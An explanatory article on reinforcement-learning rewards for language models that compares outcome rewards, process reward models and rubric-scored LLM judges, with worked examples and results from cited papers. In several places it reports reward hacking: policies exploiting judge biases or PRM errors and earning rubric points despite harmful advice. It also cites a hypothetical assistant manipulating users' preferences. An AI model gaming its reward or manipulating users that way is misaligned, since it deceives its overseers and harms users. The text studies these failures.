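# Grading final outputs with LLM judges and rubrics instead of rewarding each step in reinforcement learning

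## Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning, a large language model (LLM) can be rewarded for its final output or for each step along the way. To grade a final output, a second LLM, called the judge, compares it with a list of criteria, called a rubric, and returns a score. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that score well. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding final outputs or steps trains better models, and some doubt that an LLM's score should be used as a reward at all.

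The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including any searches or code the policy runs. An *outcome reward* is a single score for a whole rollout, based on its final output. A *process reward* scores how the policy did the work, either step by step or over the whole record of steps. Early research on process rewards studied only the step-by-step kind.

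### One problem, four graders

Whether a solution is marked correct can depend on whether the grader checks only the final answer or each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution from one of its models, chosen because it was bad. The problem says that a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and asks how many masks he uses every two days. The solution correctly calculates 6 masks a day, but then includes the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day" before multiplying 6 by 2 to get 12, the right answer.

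The simplest grader is a few lines of code that compare the model's answer, 12, with a stored answer of 12 and return a reward of 1. This is a *verifiable reward*. The check takes almost no compute and doesn't evaluate the reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it needs a problem that comes with an answer or a test.

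An *outcome reward model* grades a solution without the stored answer. Developers train it on many solutions, each labelled right or wrong by its final answer, to estimate the probability that a new solution's final answer is correct. It would probably score the mask solution well, though nonsense in the middle might lower its estimate.

A *process reward model* (PRM) returns a score after every step. A good one would pass the first step here and fail the second. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes between asking whether the answer is correct and asking whether the reasoning steps are sound.

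The last grader is a *judge*, a language model that receives the problem, the solution and grading instructions. The masks solution passes if the instructions require only the right number, but loses marks if they include a criterion about coherent explanation. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria with weights. Judges usually write an assessment before giving a score, so Lambert classifies them as generative reward models, unlike the older scalar reward models, which learn from human preferences and return only a number.

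### From a score to an update

An algorithm has to turn these scores into changes in the policy. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G rollouts, 64 of them in that paper, and a grader gives each a reward r. The *advantage* of rollout i is

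$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The subscript t stands for the token, but with an outcome reward every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how much each token's change in probability can contribute to the update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

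*DeepSeekMath* also defines a version for step rewards. A PRM scores every step of every rollout, and the algorithm normalises all those scores together in the same way. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the mask problem, each with two steps, and a PRM that makes no mistakes gives a step 1 if the work is correct so far and 0 otherwise. Under both schemes, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

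| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token | Step scores | Advantage in step 1 | Advantage in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, answer 12 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2 | +1 |
| "2 days in a day", answer 12 | 1 | +1 | 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 a day, then multiplies by 3, answer 18 | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Adds 3 and 2 to get 5 a day, answer 10 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −2 | −1 |

The outcome reward reinforces the nonsense in the second row as strongly as the sound reasoning in the first. It also penalizes the third rollout's good opening step. Step rewards fix the first problem completely but the second only partly. They don't penalize the good opening step, but they don't reinforce it either, because the bad step after it cancels its score.

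### Why researchers expected step rewards to win

Both faults were reasons to expect more from dense rewards, which arrive at many points in a rollout, than from sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end. One expected benefit was faster learning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as *credit assignment*, working out which parts of a rollout deserve the reward or the blame. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that a particular solution failed provides little information. A step label locates the error and establishes that everything before it was correct. *DeepSeekMath* likewise says that a reward at the end "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics.

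The other reason for rewarding steps was that a policy rewarded only for right answers has no incentive to reach them by valid reasoning. In subjects less clear-cut than arithmetic, the resulting shortcut might be worse than a mistake about days. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that is rewarded for its users' total satisfaction and learns to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the later change in preferences adds nothing to the reward for the earlier action. Their rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

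### The first comparisons

Uesato's team at DeepMind tested outcome and process feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Their purest outcome method was expert iteration, a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO. It started from the model prompted with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. The purest process method used no reinforcement learning and only fine-tuned the model to imitate human-written solutions. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels.

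The team measured final-answer error and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step. At test time, each system again produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice of final solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
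| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on correct answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement on outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on outcome model's scores | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two rows show the best-known result. Both kinds of feedback produced about equally good answers, but the policy trained with feedback on answers alone made reasoning errors more often. The trace figures are noisy. The 19.8% error rate falls to 7.9% if both raters must find an error and rises to 31.7% if only one must.

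The bottom two rows show that a reward model trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on human step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's running predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model learns to recognise a bad step more easily than it learns to compute the answer, and they caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. The experiment is therefore good evidence for rewarding something that tracks the reasoning, but much weaker evidence for paying people to label steps.

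Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (built on GPT-4), harder problems from the MATH benchmark of competition-style problems, and about eighty times as many step labels. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The team mostly gave them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct.

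On 500 held-out problems, the process reward model (PRM) picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time when choosing among 1,860 samples per problem, clearly beating both an outcome reward model and majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Because the two reward models had trained on different data, a fairer small-scale test used the large PRM in place of human labellers and varied only the kind of label used to train the reward models. Step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. The curves also suggested that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that the gap widens as step labels are added, which could reconcile this finding with the earlier result.

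The team kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and left reinforcement learning against the PRM for later work, so the 78.2% measures how well the PRM chooses among solutions that model produced. Training would put more pressure on the PRM's scores, because the model would change in response to them and drift towards whatever the PRM overrates. Selection alone can expose such errors when there are enough samples. On the easiest problems, the outcome model's picks got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's did not.

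### Step labels without annotators

Human step labels are expensive, so later work replaced them with sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it eight times. The "hard" version labels the step good if any of the eight endings is correct, and the "soft" version uses the fraction that are. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation by searching for the first error. They sample endings from the midpoint of a solution. If any ending is correct, the error must lie in the second half, and if none is, it probably lies in the first. Repeating this on the faulty half finds the error in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of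 the solution's length. They collected over 1.5 million step labels with no human annotation.

These labels estimate whether a step will lead to the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. In the mask problem, almost any model that continues from "2 days in a day" and a total of 12 will answer 12, so sampling marks the absurd step as good. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares PRMs trained on different kinds of label. It tests how well each PRM finds the first error in a solution, using an F1 score that balances catching errors against passing correct work. Sampled labels on 860,000 solutions gave 40.1, and labels from a language model judge on the same solutions gave 46.5. The human labels of PRM800K, on fewer than a third as many solutions, gave 56.5. But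 the PRMs that were better at finding errors were slightly worse at choosing the best of eight solutions, averaging 65.9% with sampled labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 64.9% with human labels. A plain majority vote beat all three at 66.2%.

Automatic labels made it practical to try step rewards in training. Wang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Rewards after each step raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from a learned outcome model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. When the PRM chose among samples from the trained model, accuracy rose further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. On MATH, this gain was larger than the gain from training. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step rewards also beat GRPO with outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

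Step rewards beat outcome rewards in both cases, but the models were small and the outcome reward came from another learned model rather than from a direct check of the answer. Later findings have been less favorable to step rewards. In a survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often help in selecting among samples but that their advantage is "less clear in online RL", and *VeriGate* (2026) attributes part of the problem to policies that exploit a PRM's systematic errors.

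### The language model as judge

LLM judges were first used for evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots, whose open-ended answers no fixed rule can grade. They had GPT-4 compare two answers, grade one answer alone, or grade with a reference solution. On their set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where both stated a preference, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Judges tended to favour the answer they saw first, and two of the three models tested preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 91% of cases (GPT-4 did so in 9%). GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials,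 including one for a problem it could solve by itself, where the answer it was grading misled it. Showing it a reference answer it had produced beforehand cut the failures to 3. Errors like these are tolerable in evaluation if they average out over many comparisons, but training rewards a policy for producing answers that exploit them.

This work has led to three views. The first is that a capable judge with a good rubric can score the final output well enough to make step rewards unnecessary. The second is that long tasks still need step rewards in addition to a score for the final output. The third is that rewards should not depend on a model's judgement at all, and should come from answer checks, tests and other rules that a policy cannot sway with persuasive text.

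## How a rubric and a judge turn an answer into a reward

Grading only the final output requires a judge whose scores are good enough to train on. A person or a model first writes a rubric for the prompt. The judge then checks each answer against the rubric, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. GRPO uses the differences between the answers' scores to update the policy.

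### Writing the criteria

A rubric breaks one hard question, whether an answer is good, into several easier ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric atomic when each question has a yes-or-no answer. With an analytic rubric, the judge instead scores broader qualities, such as accuracy or tone. Judges can also use rubrics to grade intermediate steps, but the rubrics below are for finished answers, and most are atomic or close to it.

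Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe writes that researchers arrived at such rubrics gradually, moving from one general judge prompt to prompts for a domain, a task or a single question.

Expert time is expensive, so models write the rubrics for most training sets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini a question and a reference answer, and asked for 7 to 20 one-sentence criteria. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a grader without expertise could apply it. The model also gave each criterion a label and a weight: 5 for Essential, 3 or 4 for Important, 1 or 2 for Optional, and −1 or −2 for a Pitfall, meaning a common mistake.

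One sample question describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial and 3 for showing the calculation. A judge needs little medical knowledge to check these items. But if the reference answer is wrong, answers that repeat its mistake earn points.

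Pitfalls need careful wording. The medical sample gives −1 to an item that describes a fault, that the answer "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. A sample science rubric also gives −1 to an item that describes good behaviour, that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. A judge that took the second item literally would deduct a point from a correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively for training, so avoiding one adds to the score.

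### From verdicts to a number

The judge usually returns its verdicts in a structured format that code can read. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge receives one criterion at a time and returns a yes or no with a short justification. Other methods put the whole rubric in one prompt and get all the scores at once. Code can check some criteria, such as word limits, without a judge.

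Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for combining the verdicts. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion k, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets and the absolute weights of the faults it avoids, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights.

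Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 for advising cool running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, 2 for suggesting a loose covering, and −2 for recommending butter. The absolute values of the weights sum to 12. The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Water (5) | Doctor (3) | Covering (2) | Butter (−2) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only A passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
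| A | yes | yes | no | no | 10/12 = 0.83 | +1.37 | +1.73 |
| B | yes | no | no | no | 7/12 = 0.58 | +0.34 | −0.58 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | 5/12 = 0.42 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | no | no | 2/12 = 0.17 | −1.37 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.243, so A's advantage is 0.333 divided by 0.243, or 1.37. The verdicts on B show what it left out, but GRPO uses only B's reward of 0.58 and makes the whole answer slightly more likely. A rubric, however detailed, is therefore still an outcome reward. *MatrixReward* (2026) instead uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. That would reduce A's advantage to 1.19 and B's to 0.30 without changing their order.

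The pass/fail reward in the last column passes only A and penalises B, C and D equally, although B gives the most important advice and C recommends butter. If the policy had not produced A, every pass/fail reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, whereas the rubric would still rank B above C and C above D. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes this partial credit as most useful early in training, when nearly every answer is imperfect. The four burn criteria allow 16 patterns of verdicts, which give 10 different rewards because some patterns add up to the same total.

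They also argue that splitting up the judgement averages out some of the judge's mistakes. If the errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have the same variance, the variance of the total falls by a factor of

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

where all weights count as positive. For the burn rubric this is 144/42, or about 3.4. Four equal weights would give 4, so relying heavily on one criterion loses some of the benefit. Mistakes that a judge makes consistently, such as a liking for confident answers, don't average out at all.

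### Credit for doing nothing wrong

Answer D contains none of the advice but still earns 0.17 for not mentioning butter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses another common formula that doesn't give this credit. It adds the weights of the positive criteria met, subtracts the weights of the faults committed, divides by the total of the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The four burn answers would then score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. *MetaRubric* (2026) gets the same effect by reducing every score by a fixed amount, equal to the credit available for avoiding faults.

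Under GRPO, both formulas give the same advantages unless clipping changes a score. The second set of scores is the first set shifted and stretched, and normalising within the group removes both changes. With clipping, an answer that gives no useful advice and also recommends butter would have its score under the second formula raised from −0.2 to 0, the same as D. That answer would then get no penalty for recommending butter. The first formula gives that answer 0 and D 0.17. Raw scores also matter when developers use them outside GRPO, for instance to keep only answers above some threshold for fine-tuning.

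Both formulas share a more serious weakness. Answer C omits the most important advice and recommends something harmful, yet it earns 0.42. An answer that advised cool water and also recommended butter would earn 0.42 too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the term "compensation" for the way a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Under the prompt that Gunjal and colleagues use to write medical rubrics, an answer missing an Essential item is invalid, but a weighted sum only deducts some points.

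*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore applies a gate before the sum. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If cool water were the essential criterion for the burn, C and D would both get 0. B's advantage would rise from 0.34 to 0.63, and C's would fall from −0.34 to −0.97. The disadvantage is that the reward would no longer distinguish C from D, and a group in which every answer failed the gate would provide no signal.

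### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran one of the main early tests of whether rubrics improve training. They say their method generalises verifiable rewards, because a rubric with a single criterion that code can check, such as a match with a stored answer, is an ordinary verifiable reward. They built two datasets of about 20,000 questions each from public collections. One covers medicine, and half of its questions are about diagnosis. The other follows the topics of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The models that wrote the rubrics could produce up to 20 criteria per question but averaged 7.5.

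The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. GRPO trained it for 300 steps with 16 answers per question, and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini acted as judge. The team compared five ways of producing the reward:

- *Direct Likert*: the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. (A Likert scale is a rating scale of this kind.)
- *Reference Likert*: the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference answer.
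- *Predefined rubric*: the judge applies four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, to every question.
- *Explicit aggregation*: the judge checks each criterion of the question's own rubric, and a weighted sum combines the verdicts. Essential items count 1.0, Pitfalls 0.9, Important items 0.7 and Optional items 0.3.
- *Implicit aggregation*: the judge reads the question's whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

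Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat direct Likert ratings by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, but its lead over reference Likert was small. Predefined rubrics did poorly, which the team attributes to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires. HealthBench scores also come from a judge, again GPT-4o-mini, so some of the larger gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond is a cleaner test because it has fixed answers.

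Implicit aggregation, in which the judge weighs the criteria in its own way, produced the best reward. This fits poorly with the usual account of rubrics, in which transparent criteria and weights make the score trustworthy. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice to the developer.

A second experiment helps show where the gains come from. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, which come with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use implicit aggregation.

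| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| 1–10 rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score by about 8 points over a bare rating, and using both raised it by 12. The paper reports that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpasses reference ratings, but the difference is 0.3 points. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' if the model had a reference answer when writing them. Without one, using a better model to write the rubrics helped only somewhat. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and those of five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

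The details of the rubric mattered less. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the extra criteria helped. Removing the Pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. The team suspects that models write weak Pitfalls because anticipating another model's errors takes expertise.

Rubrics also seemed to help weaker judges. For about 3,000 HealthBench questions, the team paired an answer approved by clinicians with a version that a model had deliberately made worse, and checked how often judges of various sizes scored the better one higher. Rubrics improved every judge, and the smaller ones most. The team then trained policies with four of the judges:

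| Judge | Score with rubric | Score with direct Likert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Scores were higher with the rubric each time, but the margin was 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter judge and 4.7 with the 7-billion one. The claim that rubrics make up for a small judge in training depends mostly on the 7-billion result. With rubrics, the smallest judge also produced a better policy than judges two and four times its size, which suggests the results are fairly noisy.

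### Judges that write their own principles

With fixed rubrics, someone has to write one for every question. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a judge to write its own rubrics. Given a question and one or more answers, their model, DeepSeek-GRM, generates principles suited to them, critiques each answer against those principles, and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

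In a preliminary test, how much principles helped a judge depended on their quality. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgements, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Google's smaller Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones.

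The team therefore trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles. It first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgements, after discarding judgements that favoured the wrong answer and questions that every sample got right. It then trained this judge further with GRPO. A judgement received a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best in the data, and −1 otherwise. This reward follows a fixed rule, but the labels it uses often record people's preferences.

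The judge writes different principles each time it runs, so its ratings of the same answer differ, and the answer's final score is their sum. Summing also gives a finer scale, since 32 ratings from 1 to 10 can separate answers that would tie at 7 in a single rating. A scalar *meta reward model* estimates whether each judgement is sound, and only the better half count toward the sum.

DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy, averaged over four reward-model benchmarks, was 67.9% with one sample, 70.6% with 8 and 71.0% with 32, so most of the benefit of voting came from the first 8 samples. Filtering raised the last two figures to 72.0% and 72.8%, above GPT-4o's 71.3%. But on the benchmark that tests for objectively correct answers, the filtered 32-sample version scored 63.2%, while a scalar reward model that the team built on the same base model and compatible data scored 66.7%. These benchmarks test only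 the judge, and the team left using DeepSeek-GRM to train a policy for future work.

### Judges with a source the policy never sees

Giving a judge information that the policy lacks can also make it more reliable. Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, started from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents held by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B turned them into questions, each with a passage from the source document and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. During training, the policy receives only the question, while the judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also receives the passage, the rubric and the policy's answer. The judge can award part of a criterion's weight. If the code can't parse an output, the policy receives a reward of zero.

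The judge can use the hidden passage to check facts it might not have learned. Because the policy can't see the passage, it can't raise its score by copying from it and has to produce a good answer from what it has already learned. On held-out questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 26.1% of the available reward before training, 41.8% after imitating answers from the same documents, and 71.7% after GRPO with the rubrics.

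The same judge model produced the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the rise to 71.7% could come from answers that score higher with that judge without being better. Results on outside benchmarks with fixed answers suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on its Diamond subset, but only from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH. The base model's GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the gain there may come from answering multiple-choice questions more consistently. The figures come from a single training run.

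### Larger and harder rubrics

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, addresses the problem of generic criteria. Several decent answers can all meet such criteria, and their equal scores give GRPO no training signal. RubricHub contains about 110,000 questions with generated rubrics, covering medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. The rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each.

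Several models write each rubric in three stages. First, each model drafts criteria, given a response to the question and a list of principles for good rubrics. Next, a model merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model compares two of the best available responses and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an edge case in linear time. Even the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, which leaves plenty of room for improvement during training.

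Training on the medical rubrics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised Qwen3-14B-Base's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. Fine-tuning the model on answers selected by rubric score before this training raised the result to 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. HealthBench is a set of medical rubrics, so it closely resembles the training task. On GPQA-Diamond, where a checklist can't help directly, the model improved from 38.8 to 58.5, still far below GPT-5's 85.7.

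Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained on each version. Training with the new rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the originals. Part of the difference is probably due to the newer models that wrote the new rubrics. On RubricHub's own medical questions, training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from a simple prompt gave 60.9, and the full three-stage process added 5.3 points.

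Negative criteria were a problem here too, lowering the HealthBench score from 66.2 with positive criteria alone to 63.2. The team attributes the drop to the judge, which is less accurate at detecting faults in an answer than at detecting good content. This is a practical reason to drop penalties, but without them a policy can add harmful advice without losing reward, as long as the answer also includes the useful items.

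### Training the writer and the judge together

None of these rubric pipelines trains the rubric's author on whether its rubrics lead to correct judgements. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. One writes a rubric for a question, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Both models receive a reward when the judge chooses the answer marked as preferred in the training data, and the judge receives a little more for addressing every criterion.

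Training the writer and the judge at the same time would be unstable, because each would be adapting to a model that was also changing. Training therefore alternates between updating the judge with the writer fixed and updating the writer with the judge fixed. Average accuracy over a set of reward-model benchmarks was 74.8% when the judge was trained first and 72.4% when the writer was trained first, presumably because a poor judge provides little information about which rubrics are good. A comparable pair of models trained separately by imitation reached 70.1%, and the untrained Qwen3 model reached 58.9%.

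In Rubric-ARM, the rubric writer labels each item a hard rule or a principle instead of giving it a numerical weight, and the judge applies the hard rules first. One test question defines war at length and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Another judge model chose an answer about armed conflict, but Rubric-ARM chose correctly because its first hard rule required the answer to address thumb wars.

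To train a policy, Rubric-ARM compares each new answer with a baseline answer, the one the policy writes when it always picks the most likely next token. It compares them twice, swapping their order the second time, because judges tend to favour one position. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both. GRPO with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on instruction-following and preference benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, while using a judge that reasons without this kind of training gave 52.3. The method depends on its preference data. If people preferred longer answers in that data, for example, training would reward the rubric writer for criteria that favour length.

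### The cost in judge calls

Developers pay for each question's rubric once, but for judging every time the policy produces an answer. The number of judge calls per answer depends mainly on whether the judge grades the criteria together or one at a time.

| Method | Answers per question | Judge calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, implicit | 16 | 16 |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, explicit | 16 | about 120, one per criterion |
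| Hidden source passage | 32 | 32, each including the passage |
| RubricHub, medicine and writing | 8 | more than 240 if each criterion takes a call |
| Rubric-ARM | any number | 2 per answer, plus 1 call to write the rubric |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtered votes | several in one call | 8 or 32 per set of answers, plus a check of each vote |

Bhattarai and colleagues use 64 questions in each training step, which requires 2,048 judge calls, and these calls take up most of the running time. Checking each of the 5 to 10 criteria in a separate call would take 10,000 to 20,000 calls per step. Running time also depends on the length of each call. On 100 test comparisons, Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds to write the rubrics and judge the answers, while several judges that reason at length took between 170 and 380 seconds.

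These costs give developers a reason to use cheaper judges. Li and colleagues tried four judges with these longer rubrics in RubricHub's medical training. The policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench when trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.3 with a 30-billion one, 66.2 with a 120-billion one and 66.4 with a 235-billion one, a gap of about 6 points between the smallest judge and the two largest. The team chose the 120-billion-parameter judge because the largest was several times slower.

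## The case for grading only the final output

Researchers who favour grading only the final output argue that step rewards are hard to define, expensive to label and easy to exploit. They also argue that a policy rewarded for good results learns to reason well without step rewards, because bad reasoning usually leads to bad results. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, where a rule can check the answer. Rubrics would extend the same approach to work that no rule can check.

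### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, though its precursor, R1-Zero, is a better example of training on checked outcomes alone. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, without first showing it any worked solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), all of its rewards came from rules that matched answers, ran code or checked the format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The released R1 therefore went through more stages, including fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples and a final round of reinforcement learning that added rewards from learned preference models.

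DeepSeek also tried a PRM and gave it up. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives three reasons. The first is that general reasoning doesn't divide naturally into small steps. A long chain of thought contains guesses, checks and fresh starts, so it is harder to grade line by line than a textbook solution. If a policy tries x = 3, checks it and moves on to x = 4 when it fails, a PRM that penalised the wrong guess would discourage a useful habit. DeepSeek similarly notes that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

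DeepSeek's second reason is that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may label steps poorly, and human labelling doesn't scale. Its third reason is that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining the scorer to keep up with the policy takes more compute and complicates the training pipeline.

The team found that PRMs were good at reranking finished responses and guiding searches, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. The team gives no figures and cautions that its failure doesn't prove that PRMs can't work, so its account is useful testimony from a leading developer but not a measured comparison.

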